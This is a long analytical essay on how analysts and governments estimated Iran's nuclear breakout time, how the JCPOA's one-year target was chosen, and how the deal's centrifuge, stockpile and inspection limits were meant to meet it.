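Machine output matters most among the purely technical assumptions, and every IR-1 value in the table is one that somebody has proposed. Heinonen and Henderson, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, reported that the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran 0.66. The highest figure comes from Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in August 2014 that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs"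 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took him to mean SWU of hexafluoride, converted the number to 1.3 SWU of uranium and concluded that the true breakout time under the deal might be seven or eight months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 1.3 SWU is poorly supported. It is a politician's upper limit, and the IAEA data cited alongside it show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. A drafter of the US fact sheet on the 2013 interim deal defended 1 SWU in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. The paper argues that Iran had wanted to present the world with a large stock of enriched uranium as an accomplished fact, and so had little reason to run its centrifuges below capacity for eight years.

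Nobody had a record of that length for newer machines. In 2013 Albright's group and engineers at the University of Virginia modelled a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges fed with 3.5% enriched uranium. The breakout time was 2.2 months if each centrifuge was rated at 5 SWU a year, and 4.5 months if it was rated at 3. IAEA data on a working cascade later pointed to about 3.6 SWU a year.

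The supply of uranium feed can limit breakout time even when there are plenty of centrifuges. In a worked example from March 2021, the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* starts with 20% enriched uranium and cascades rated at 6,000 SWU a year. At 17.7 SWU per kilogram, the cascades could produce twelve significant quantities a year, which implies a breakout time of one month. But each significant quantity would require nearly 130 kg of the 20% uranium. The example assumes the state already has this material. Otherwise, the state would have to produce it first.

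Breakout time depends on the enrichment of the feed as well as its mass. With tails at 0.3%, starting from 4.5% enriched uranium instead of 3.5% cuts the remaining enrichment work by 16%. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put the saving in time at up to 15 to 20%. They could not tell from the IAEA's report exactly how enriched much of Iran's stock was in February 2020, so they made two estimates. Assuming 4.5% gave a breakout time of 3.1 months, while assuming 3.5% and adding about three weeks for set-up gave 4.6 months. They published the midpoint, 3.8 months.

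**The amount of uranium needed per bomb** has a disproportionate effect on breakout time. In the JCPOA case, the enriched stock supplies the first 7.6 kg quickly and every later kilogram comes from natural uranium, so needing one kilogram less saves a little over two weeks. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2015 that Iran might manage with less than the IAEA's figure. Brookings replied that a government risking everything on its first bomb would prefer certainty to a smaller design that might fail. That is a sensible guess about behaviour, but it doesn't show that a bomb physically requires the IAEA's figure.

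An existing stock of enriched uranium shortens the time to a first bomb more than the time to an arsenal. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks nuclear exports, calculated in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges would need at least 2.3 months to make the material for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five. The first bomb would come mainly from the existing stock, and the later ones mostly from natural uranium, which takes longer to enrich.

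**Set-up time** is the time needed to reinstall any stored machines and to reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel so that it can make weapon-grade uranium. In February 2022, JINSA, a Washington think tank that opposed a return to the deal, estimated the breakout time under a revived agreement. JINSA (2022) allowed three weeks to reinstall equipment, two weeks to reconfigure the cascades, and just over 21 weeks to enrich uranium in three stages. The total is 26.2 weeks, or about six calendar months, but JINSA reported it as 6.5 months, apparently by counting four weeks to a month.

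Reconfiguring the cascades for two weeks adds little to a breakout estimate of a year, but it would triple the total in the 60% case with three IR-6 cascades. As a state's stock becomes more enriched, its breakout time depends less on separative work and more on how well its technicians have prepared. Outsiders can calculate the separative work, but they mostly can't see the preparation.

### How one calculation gave both 18 months and two

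A dispute during the nuclear talks shows how much assumptions can change a breakout estimate. An Iranian website published an apparently semi-official study claiming that Iran would need at least 18 months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. In *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, Albright and Stricker accepted the study's range for total centrifuge output, 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year, but changed the other inputs.

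| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| The study's enrichment time: 9,000 centrifuges, natural uranium, 10,000 SWU per bomb | 12–18 |
| Use 6,000 SWU per bomb | 6.7–10.5 |
| Start from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium | 2.2–3.5 |
| Use all 18,000 installed IR-1s | 1.1–1.8 |
| Add some weeks for reconfiguration | 2–3 |

The study mistakenly counted cascade inefficiency twice, raising 6,000 SWU to 10,000 to allow for it even though the figure for each centrifuge already included it. It also chose to ignore the enriched stock and half of the installed machines, which is hard to defend because a government racing for a bomb would use both. The study allowed at least six months for reconfiguration, but Albright and Stricker thought weeks were enough and noted that Iranian nuclear officials had talked of about a day.

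Starting from the stock of enriched uranium made the biggest difference, cutting the time by about two thirds. This is consistent with the formula, since enriching uranium from 3.5% to 90% takes 37% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium.

### Albright's group and the US government

Albright's group publishes its method in more detail than most. The group starts from the formula and then lengthens the result, because it thinks simple ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate the time Iran would need. The corrections come from the computer simulations with the University of Virginia and from data on how Iran's centrifuges had run. They account for breakages, the losses from enriching in several stages, and cascades that are far from ideal. The group counts 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, which contains about a tenth less uranium-235 than the 25 kg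 the IAEA uses.

The uncorrected formula gives shorter breakout times than the simulations of the hypothetical IR-2m plant. For 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium and tails at 0.3%, it gives 1.4 months where the simulations gave 2.2, and 2.4 months where they gave 4.5. Set-up time may explain some of the difference, but an estimate of Iran's breakout time from the uncorrected formula is still probably too low by a third or more.

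The group's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months for January 2016, when the JCPOA's limits took effect, assuming that Iran would reinstall stored IR-1s at two cascades a month. With the same reinstallation rate, the same 25 kg and 0.9 SWU per machine, the formula without corrections for inefficiency gives about eight months. The corrections therefore add roughly four months.

The US government has published its results but not its full method. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told the Senate in 2015 that the deal would extend breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and credited experts at the national laboratories with the technical analysis. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015), published in the New York Times, described a secret replica of Iranian nuclear facilities at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the Arms Control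 Association, the newspaper reported that the United States used a cascade of IR-1 centrifuges to check its assumptions about their performance.

Testing a cascade has an advantage over inferring output from IAEA reports, because engineers can change how the cascade runs and measure the results. It is less useful for estimating how people would perform, because American technicians working without a deadline can't show how many centrifuges an Iranian crew would break while reinstalling thousands in a hurry.

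Kuperman's main complaint was that it is "laughable" to assume that Iran would break out with only 5,060 centrifuges while some 14,000 sat in storage. The Brookings commentary answers that the official estimate had taken reinstallation into account. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. At that speed it would need more than two years to reinstall the stored machines, and rushing tends to destroy them. Those installation rates work out at between two and three cascades a month, so the two a month that Albright's group assumes is, if anything, a little slow.

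The official estimate is weaker in its assumption about which machines Iran would reinstall. About 1,000 of those in storage were IR-2ms, each able to enrich roughly as much as four IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard write that senior Energy Department officials privately confirmed more than once that the twelve-month figure excluded the IR-2ms. Their group's own estimate is also about twelve months without these machines, but falls to seven or eight months with them. Iran put an IR-2m cascade back into use early in its breaches of the deal in 2019, which supports including them.

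The blog post *Coming Up Short* uses a cruder model that makes the effect of reinstalling centrifuges easy to follow. It starts with 300 kg of 3.67% uranium and 5,000 SWU a year, and adds two IR-1 cascades each month. Iran then has the 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium it needs by the end of the seventh month, and takes just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. Reconfiguration brings the nine-month total closer to a year. The model treats the 300 kg of gas as 300 kg of uranium, and correcting that adds about three weeks. It also discards tails at 1.5% in the last stage, which shortens that stage but requires about 19% more work overall than tails at 0.3% throughout.

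The post then assumes that Iran adds IR-6s, at about 6 SWU each, instead of IR-1s, and installs six cascades a month, the pace it reached in 2025. Breakout time under the same JCPOA limits drops to four or five months. Even if Iran starts with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium, breakout takes only six or seven months. These results depend on Iran having enough new centrifuges ready to install, and *Coming Up Short* says nobody outside Iran knows whether it does. If it does, the speed of installation matters more than the number of centrifuges running on the first day, and a limit on running centrifuges lengthens breakout time much less than it did in 2015.

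### A worst case is not a forecast

Most published breakout times are meant as minimums. Albright and Burkhard describe theirs as a "credible worst-case estimate", the shortest realistic time given what outsiders know about Iran's programme. They reject an average or best estimate because the programme was changing fast and much of it was secret, so they saw no sound way to assign probabilities to the possible cases. Their estimate allows for ordinary inefficiency and breakage, but not for all the mishaps that had delayed Iran before. The Wisconsin Project says the real time would be longer than its own figures.

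This is a reasonable way to plan, because governments that prepare for a breakout of three months lose little if it would really take five, whereas the opposite mistake could be disastrous. But breakout time is only an estimate of how soon Iran could have the material if it decided today and almost everything went well. It doesn't measure how likely Iran is to decide, or how likely things are to go well if it does. Breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year to June 2020, but the Arms Control Association points out that the State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon and had not decided to build one.

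The actual breakout time can be shorter than a worst-case estimate, because the estimate covers only the machines, stocks and sites that the analyst chose to count. The official twelve-month estimate, for example, left out the IR-2m centrifuges and any secret plant. A reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell what was counted.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) goes further and argues that there is no clock. It accepts breakout time as convenient shorthand for capacity but not as a threshold that would matter in a real attempt, partly because testing a first weapon would use up the uranium and reveal Iran's plans. This objection is weaker when breakout times are used only to compare sets of limits. If one set gives twelve months and another gives six under the same assumptions, the first leaves more time to respond,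 even if neither estimate would match a real attempt.

*Uranium*, a chapter in a Belfer Center guide to the 2015 deal, notes that Iran could not be confident of its own breakout time either, because it had never practised making highly enriched uranium and might meet unforeseen problems. A government that has to finish before anyone can stop it cares how long the work might take if things go badly, which no published worst-case estimate measures. By 2022 Iran had removed much of this doubt by producing uranium enriched to 60%.

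## Choosing one year as the target, 2013–2015

In November 2013 Iran and six world powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) made an interim deal in Geneva, the *Joint Plan of Action* (JPOA; E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013). It ran for a renewable six months and froze most of Iran's programme while they negotiated a final agreement. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, keep half of its near-20% uranium as oxide powder for reactor fuel, and dilute the rest. It also agreed not to feed gas into the thousands of centrifuges that were installed but idle, and to let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow every day. In return the six powers paused their efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further and suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and the car industry.

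The JPOA took away Iran's best starting material for a bomb, its 20% enriched uranium. By the formula in the previous section, 18,000 IR-1s could enrich a bomb's worth of it to weapons grade in under two weeks of running, compared with about six weeks starting from 3.5%. But Iran kept all of those centrifuges and about 7,600 kg of low-enriched gas, of which 1,000 to 1,200 kg is enough for a first bomb. Albright credited the interim steps with lengthening breakout time, but the public US estimate in 2014 was about two months, much as it had been before the deal. The JPOA stopped that estimate from falling further, but any increase would have to come from the final agreement.

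### Where the number came from

Nobody seems to have published a calculation that gives one year as the target. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, a brief for the Wisconsin Project, traced the first prominent mention of the figure to an interview with Gary Samore, who had left the White House the year before. They date the interview to January 2014, but Bloomberg published it, as *Obama Weapons Expert*, on 18 February, the day the talks on a final deal began. Asked what President Obama would be happy with, Samore said he thought the United States would settle for a year between an Iranian decision to build a bomb and the production of the material for it. He said Iran might keep a couple of thousand centrifuges and a much smaller stock of uranium. A year's notice, he said, would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". He did not mention using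 the time for sanctions, and he gave the talks almost no chance of success.

A month later Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until mid-2013, declined to name a single figure, while people outside government were talking about six to twelve months. In *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, Einhorn (2014) argued that the right breakout time depended on the rest of the agreement. A shorter time would deter Iran if it expected inspectors to catch it early and expected severe consequences, but the time had to be longer if detection was doubtful or the threats were not believable. He wrote that the choice would come down to "a political judgment".

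John Kerry, the US secretary of state, was also careful when he testified on 8 April 2014. Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014) records him saying that breakout time was then about two months and that six to twelve months would be "significantly more", but refusing to say he would settle for that. Robert Menendez, the committee's chairman, objected that he had not supported years of sanctions to get six or twelve months' notice.

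That exchange helps to explain why the top of the range became the target. In May Samore told Adam Garfinkle that a breakout time of a year, held for a decade or more, would be "sellable" in Washington, and that anything less would be harder to defend. He also called breakout time "kind of an arbitrary and somewhat artificial way to measure a deal" in the interview, published in *Nuclear Know How* (Garfinkle, 2014). By October Kerry was describing a minimum of a year as a clear standard. In January 2015 his deputy, Antony Blinken, told the Senate that the administration's "entire focus" was on keeping Iran from making a bomb's worth of material in less than a year. Soon afterwards the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called a one-year minimum the six powers' "key red line".

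The parties then included the figure in the framework they announced in Lausanne on 2 April 2015. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the framework would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. The ten-year duration was also a compromise. According to Einhorn, the United States had wanted about twenty years and Iran five or fewer.

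### What could be done in a year

The usual justification for one year was that it would give inspectors time to detect a breach and governments time to confirm it, impose sanctions and, if those failed, strike before Iran had the material for a bomb. Several people tried to estimate how long each step would take.

Heinonen's estimates of detection time, given earlier, run from two weeks for an open breach to three months or more for a concealed one. In March 2015 he wrote a Washington Post article with Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh, now available from Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*. The article described what would have to happen after a suspected breach. American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories would have to verify the evidence. The IAEA would then have to argue with Iran about access, and the Security Council, where Russia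 and China have vetoes, would have to agree on a response. Each stage could take months. Menendez said that every earlier round of sanctions had needed at least six months' lead time before it could be enforced, and longer to enforce in practice.

| Step | Open breakout | Concealed or disputed breach |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors detect it | Up to 2 weeks | 3 months or more |
| US agencies check the evidence | Little to check | Possibly months |
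| IAEA seeks access and takes formal action | 1–2 weeks | Possibly months |
| Security Council agrees on sanctions | A few months | A few months |
| Sanctions become enforceable | 6 months or more | 6 months or more |
| Air strikes, if ordered | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |

If Iran broke out openly, new sanctions would take effect after about ten months, leaving perhaps two months for them to change Iranian leaders' minds. If Iran concealed the breakout, the year could end before the sanctions took effect.

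The second column is too harsh. Many of the delays that Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh describe involve small or ambiguous breaches, and a dispute over access to a laboratory does not by itself bring Iran any closer to 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The year covers only the time centrifuges spend producing bomb material, which is difficult to hide for long at a declared plant. Some steps could also overlap, and the United States could act without the Security Council. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh expected Iran to cheat in small increments and never egregiously. They may well be right, but a two-year breakout time would not stop a deal from eroding in that way.

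Sanctions are less reliable than detection. Chin and Lincy quote Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, who thought it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to reverse a decision to build a bomb within a year. A government desperate enough to break an agreement openly, in front of inspectors, would already have accepted the financial cost. Kerry had similarly told Menendez that if Iran broke out, sanctions would not make the difference and the United States would probably respond at once. Chin and Lincy concluded that a one-year standard necessarily relied on the threat of force, and complained that some of its supporters did not seem to recognize this.

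If the United States would respond to a breakout with force, it is not obvious why a year's warning was better than six months'. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that there was little practical difference between six, twelve and twenty-four months, because American aircraft in the Gulf could strike within days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) went further, suggesting that Iran might be more afraid to start a breakout if it knew Washington's only option was a prompt attack than if it expected a long period of bargaining.

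Einhorn answered that a military attack would have little legitimacy unless governments had first tried everything else, which takes many months. A president with only two months also has to decide whether to go to war while analysts are still arguing about the samples. The extra time probably would not have made sanctions work, but it would have allowed a government to check its evidence, gather allies and give Iran a chance to back down. These are decent reasons for wanting more than two months, but they don't explain why the target should be twelve. Benjamin Netanyahu thought twelve months was too short when he addressed the US Congress in March 2015, as Goldston recounts in *Analysis of Bibi's Speech*.

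### Trading centrifuges for uranium

Once the negotiators had set a target in months, they could meet it in more than one way. Einhorn published combinations that Albright's group had worked out with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Gas at 3.5% | Gas at near 20% | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | About 6 months |
| 6,000 | 1,500 kg | None | About 6 months |
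| 2,000 | 1,500 kg | None | 12–14 months |
| 6,000 | 500 kg | None | 12 months |

The last two rows show the trade-off between the stock of low-enriched gas and the number of centrifuges. With 1,500 kg of gas, Iran has more than enough for a bomb without using any natural uranium. Nearly two thirds of the enrichment work is already done, so the deal has to cut the centrifuges to about 2,000 to keep the breakout time at a year. With 500 kg, Iran runs out about halfway to a bomb and has to make the rest from natural uranium, which takes far more work per kilogram, so it can have three times as many centrifuges and still need a year. A limit on the stock has this effect only if it is low. Cutting the 3.5% gas from 7,600 kg to 1,500 kg would barely delay a first bomb, because 1,500 kg is still enough for one.

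This mattered because Iran cared more about keeping its centrifuges than its uranium. President Hassan Rouhani had said that Iran would not dismantle its centrifuges, which had become a symbol of national achievement, but Iran had no immediate use for tonnes of low-enriched uranium. According to press accounts that FPRI collected, the Americans opened with a limit of 1,500 IR-1s and were later willing to consider 4,000 to 6,500. They could allow more centrifuges and still keep the one-year breakout time, provided that Iran gave up most of its uranium.

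Albright was wary of allowing Iran more centrifuges in return for a smaller uranium stockpile. *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (Albright, 2014), his Senate testimony that December, favoured no more than 4,000 to 5,000 centrifuges even with a 500 kg cap, because a cap on uranium is easy to undo. The permitted centrifuges keep producing enriched uranium, so Iran has to keep shipping it out or diluting it, and can break the limit just by stopping. Adding centrifuges, by contrast, takes visible work. FPRI described a scenario in which Iran blames a fault at a conversion plant or a delay in transport for exceeding the cap.

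According to Einhorn's paper, 4,000 IR-1s would produce about 1,100 kg of 3.5% gas a year, so 6,000 would produce about 1,650 kg. If Iran withheld its shipments, its stock would grow from 500 kg to 1,000 kg in under four months, and breakout time would fall from twelve months to not much more than six.

The JPOA had already tested this kind of cap, and observers disagreed about the result. Heinonen pointed out in his fact sheet for the Washington Institute that Iran's stock of low-enriched gas was supposed to stay below about 7.5 tonnes, and that no IAEA report since the interim deal had shown it there. Richard Nephew, who had drafted the American fact sheet on the JPOA, replied in effect in a piece for Brookings that the limit applied on particular dates. He said that Iran had exceeded 7,650 kg at various times but had come back under it by each deadline. Both accounts can be true. An excess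 of a few hundred kilograms, which hardly matters under a limit of 7,650 kg, would matter a great deal under one of 300 or 500 kg.

By February 2015 Albright had come to accept 6,000 centrifuges with a 500 kg stock, as Al-Monitor's *US experts converge on breakout formula for Iran talks* reported. Heinonen's lower estimate of seven or eight months was for a similar package with 6,500 machines. He assumed a higher output per machine and made no allowance for inefficient cascades. The Lausanne framework set both limits lower, at 5,060 working centrifuges and a 300 kg stock.

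### Iran's standard of "practical needs"

Iran came to the talks with a different test, based on its practical needs. The JPOA had said that the final deal would include an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", which the parties were to define together. Iran took these to include fuel for its power reactor at Bushehr. Samore said he had heard Rouhani argue, in public and in private, that Iran needed some 50,000 centrifuges in case Russia stopped supplying that fuel.

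No arrangement could satisfy this demand and also keep breakout time at a year. The Wisconsin Project calculated in *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* that producing a year's fuel for Bushehr takes about 100,000 separative work units (SWU), enough to make material for about 25 bombs. Einhorn made similar estimates for Iran's planned smaller reactors.

| Reactor to be fuelled | IR-1s needed |
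|---|---|
| A 10 MW research reactor, starting from 3.5% uranium | 350 |
| The Arak reactor, modified to use 5% fuel at 10–20 MW | 650–1,300 |
| Darkhovin, a planned 360 MW power reactor | 35,000 |
| Bushehr, 1,000 MW | 126,500 |

Einhorn used these numbers to argue that the two standards were compatible. Russia had contracted to fuel Bushehr for at least ten years and was willing to continue for the reactor's lifetime. Darkhovin was at least fifteen years away. The old research reactor in Tehran had enough fuel for about a decade. That left a few small research reactors, and 4,000 IR-1s could enrich more than enough uranium for them.

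Einhorn is persuasive on the engineering. Iran's demand was also odd on its own terms, since 50,000 IR-1s would have produced only about 40% of Bushehr's fuel. But his argument depends on excluding power reactors from Iran's needs, and Iran said it wanted to fuel them itself because foreigners might cut off the supply. Einhorn answered that Russia had continued to support Bushehr under heavy pressure, and that Iran could store several reloads of fuel on its own soil. Iranians could reply that talks on buying fuel for the Tehran reactor had collapsed only a few years before. Calculating how many centrifuges Iran needed would not settle the dispute, because it was about whom Iran could trust.

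Iran also attacked the American standard directly. In June 2014 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, circulated the Iranian study that put breakout at 18 months or more. In the Washington Post he called the idea that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material within months a "myth" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., Iran Experts Dispute Nuclear Bomb 'Breakout' Timeline*). The study's numbers were poor, as the previous section explained, but its publication changed Iran's public position. Until then, according to the Star Tribune's *Nuke would take years, Iran reports* (2014), Iran had said that it had never studied the question.

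### Objections to the measure

Gareth Porter, a journalist who thought the West had manufactured the Iranian nuclear scare, called breakout time "arbitrary and highly political" in a May 2014 article carried by Common Dreams. He found support for this among people who wanted strict limits. Samore told him that breakout time would be the test for any deal because it was the only thing anyone could measure. "It's a political fact of life," he said. Einhorn said at a public event that week that some people wanted a breakout time of six months or less, some a year and some two.

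Nephew defended breakout estimates as "usefully quantitative" and said they let people compare one deal with another, or with no deal. That is a better argument for having a measure than for setting it at twelve months. Still, negotiators have to choose some figure, and the arbitrariness did less harm than Porter feared. He expected Iran to reject deep cuts in its centrifuges and the talks to collapse, but within a year Iran had agreed to remove about two thirds of them.

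The measure also counted only one untested bomb. Jim Walsh told Porter that expelling inspectors to rush for a single weapon would be "silly", and Allison and Samore (2015), in *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, asked what state would do that. FPRI noted that North Korea's first two tests had failed and thought that even three bombs' worth of material would be a gamble for Iran. Nephew conceded the point and added that a state with one crude device is in the most dangerous position of all, because it invites an attack it cannot respond to.

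People who agreed on this drew opposite conclusions from it. Porter concluded that, because a dash for one bomb was implausible, Washington was making unrealistic demands to prevent something that would not happen. FPRI concluded that Iran was further from a useful arsenal than Kerry implied, so the United States could press for much more. Both conclusions also depend on a view of what Iran wanted. Counting one bomb has the advantage of caution, since a deal that gives enough time to stop the first also gives enough time to stop the second.

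Leaving weaponisation out of breakout time made Iran look closer to a weapon than it was. Crisis Group estimated that weaponisation would take a further 6 to 18 months. Porter cited a US intelligence chief who gave the Senate an estimate of three to four years in 2010, including the time to fit the weapon to a missile. Albright defended the omission with the argument given earlier, that outsiders can detect enrichment far more reliably than work on the bomb itself. That is a good reason to base the limit on enrichment, but it does not excuse politicians who told the public that Iran was two months from a bomb. Kerry, to his credit, explained to the Senate the difference between having enough material for a bomb and having a bomb.

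Secret production was a more serious problem, because nearly everyone thought it more likely than an open dash. Samore had said so in the interview that introduced the one-year figure. He thought Iran would do better to freeze its declared programme and build another plant "off in the dark" while the world was watching Natanz. Analysts cannot calculate the breakout time of an undiscovered plant because they don't know how many centrifuges it has.

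Albright answered that after the exposure of Fordow had lost Iran much of Russia's support, nobody could be sure Iran would choose the secret route again. Limits on declared centrifuges, and on the workshops that make them, would slow either route, because a secret plant also needs machines, parts and trained staff. This is right, but inspections and the limits on manufacturing provide most of the protection against a secret plant, and the breakout figure includes neither. Nephew gave an example of how the two aims, lengthening breakout time and guarding against a secret plant, could conflict. Destroying Iran's spare centrifuges would have lengthened the calculated breakout time, but Iran would then have demanded a factory to make replacements, and inspectors would have found it harder to spot machines meant for a secret plant.

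FPRI added that the same breakout time was more dangerous at Fordow than at Natanz. Natanz was exposed to air attack, so Iran might never finish a breakout there, whereas it might not be possible to stop the centrifuges at Fordow once they were running. The Lausanne framework addressed this by ending enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years, a gain that a single breakout estimate does not reflect.

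Breakout time measured Iran's capability, not its intentions. Crisis Group observed that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, yet Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. It thought wider talks on security and trade could matter more than extra months of breakout time, because they might change how threatened Iran's leaders felt. Samore agreed that a lasting solution depended on better relations, but he did not expect them while Ali Khamenei was supreme leader. Einhorn thought Iran had probably not decided whether to build a bomb, and that a longer and more visible route to the material would make it riskier to decide in favour. On that view, the limits could also influence Iran's intentions, although nobody could measure how much difference each additional month would make.

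## How the JCPOA's limits produced a year, 2015–2018

Iran and the six powers completed the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July 2015. It kept the Lausanne limits of 5,060 working centrifuges and a 300 kg stock, and set out in detail how Iran would keep to them. In exchange, the UN, the European Union and the United States agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions, including those on Iranian oil and banking. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal on 20 July. The commitments came into effect 90 days later, on "Adoption Day". Sanctions relief began on "Implementation Day", 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the required cuts. Most of the nuclear limits run from Implementation Day and most of the UN restrictions from Adoption Day, so their expiry dates fall a few months apart.

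### What each limit controlled

The deal's nuclear annex, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes as *Annex I*, sets out the detailed limits. Most of these limits correspond to a term in the breakout calculation.

| Limit | Lasts | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | Number of centrifuges |
| Another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, with no uranium on the site | 15 years | Number of centrifuges, and where they could enrich |
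| All other centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring | 15 years | Time needed to reinstall them |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | Enrichment of the starting stock |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas | 15 years | Size of the starting stock |
| Only small-scale tests of advanced centrifuges | 10 years, easing after 8½ | Future output per centrifuge |
| No uranium metal work | 15 years | Weaponisation time |
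| Arak reactor redesigned, no reprocessing of spent fuel | 15 years for reprocessing | Plutonium, which the calculation leaves out |

The limits depended heavily on one another. With 0.9 SWU a year for each IR-1, the formula used earlier gives 11.6 months of enrichment under the deal. The next table shows the effect of lifting each limit while keeping the others.

| Change | Months of enrichment |
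|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| The 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow also enrich uranium | 9.6 |
| Iran has all the 3.67% uranium it needs for a bomb | 5.1 |
| Iran keeps all 18,472 of its IR-1s running | 3.2 |
| Iran may enrich its 300 kg of gas to 20% | 1.4 |

As the last row shows, 300 kg of gas at 20% is more than enough for a bomb, so capping the stock would have achieved very little without the cap on enrichment. Iran also had to turn its remaining 20% uranium oxide into reactor fuel, dilute it or send it abroad, and could not build a plant to convert fuel back into gas.

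The deal required Iran to keep the 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz in their existing arrangement, which made reactor-grade uranium. Iran had to remove the surplus machines along with their pipework and the electrical units that drove them, so reinstalling them would take longer than if only the centrifuges had been removed. It could use stored IR-1s only as replacements for failed ones. The deal also called for an agreed way to measure centrifuge performance. According to *Uranium*, this meant that a significant improvement in the IR-1's output would break the ten-year cap even if the number of machines stayed the same.

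The research limits were meant to keep Iran from having thousands of better centrifuges ready when the ten years were up. They did not affect breakout time in 2016. Iran had to dismantle two test cascades of 164 machines each, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s. For ten years it could test only four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers, and had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together afterwards. For the two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, the annex specified welded pipes that made it impossible to draw off enriched uranium. Iranian engineers still gained knowledge from these tests that inspections could not reverse.

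Iran agreed to take out the core vessel of its Arak reactor, fill the vessel's openings with concrete, and build a smaller reactor of up to 20 megawatts with foreign help. The design figures imply about 1.1 kg of plutonium in the fuel after a run of roughly 250 days. At that rate, it would take more than seven runs to produce the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as one bomb's worth. Iran would also have to send the spent fuel abroad for the life of the reactor.

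### Guarding against a secret plant

None of these limits would slow a secret plant, so the deal relied on inspectors to track uranium and centrifuge parts from the point of production.

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which supplements the normal safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a state declares more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. Iran also accepted Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran could therefore no longer use the excuse it had given in 2002 for not declaring Natanz.

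Inspectors could enter Natanz and Fordow every day for fifteen years. They could use instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmitted their status. Heinonen had allowed up to two weeks for inspectors to notice an open breach. This equipment could shorten that considerably, and each week saved would leave as much extra time to respond as a week added to breakout time.

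Monitoring of the supply chain was to last longer. For 20 years, Iran would account for every rotor tube (the spinning part of a centrifuge) and every bellows (the flexible joint in some rotors). Inspectors would also watch the machines that made them. For 25 years, inspectors would track uranium ore concentrate, the product of uranium mills, to the plant that converted it for further use. A secret enrichment plant would therefore need an unrecorded supply of both centrifuges and uranium.

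The centrifuge count began with an inventory that Iran supplied. If Iran had hidden finished rotors before 2016, counting the declared ones would not reveal them. Inspectors would have to find the missing uranium, the purchases or the hidden plant. The deal covered purchases through a "procurement channel", which for ten years required the Security Council to approve each sale of listed nuclear goods to Iran.

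The annex also set deadlines for disputes over access to undeclared sites. The IAEA would first tell Iran what it suspected and ask for an explanation. If the agency was not satisfied with the answer, it could request access, and the deadlines ran from that request.

| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or an alternative | 14 |
| The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, advises on what Iran must do | 7 |
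| Iran does it | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** |

Five of the commission's eight members could decide the matter, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU supported.

The 24-day access procedure was much better suited to finding secret enrichment than secret weapon design. Iran could not easily remove a centrifuge plant in that time, and uranium leaves traces. Henderson (2016), in *The Half-Life of the JCPOA*, reported that the IAEA found two particles of processed natural uranium in soil samples from Parchin, a site near Tehran where it suspected explosives tests, even though Iran had severely restricted the investigation. But modelling a bomb on a computer leaves no uranium behind. The deal permanently banned such modelling and several kinds of explosives work, but the Institute for Contemporary Affairs, an Israeli research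 group, complained that inspectors could not track the experts who would do this work. That slightly overstates the problem, since inspectors could ask to visit a suspect laboratory, though they would need a tip from an intelligence service to know which one.

### Snapback as designed

The other parties wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, without giving Russia or China a chance to block them. The negotiators therefore had the Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

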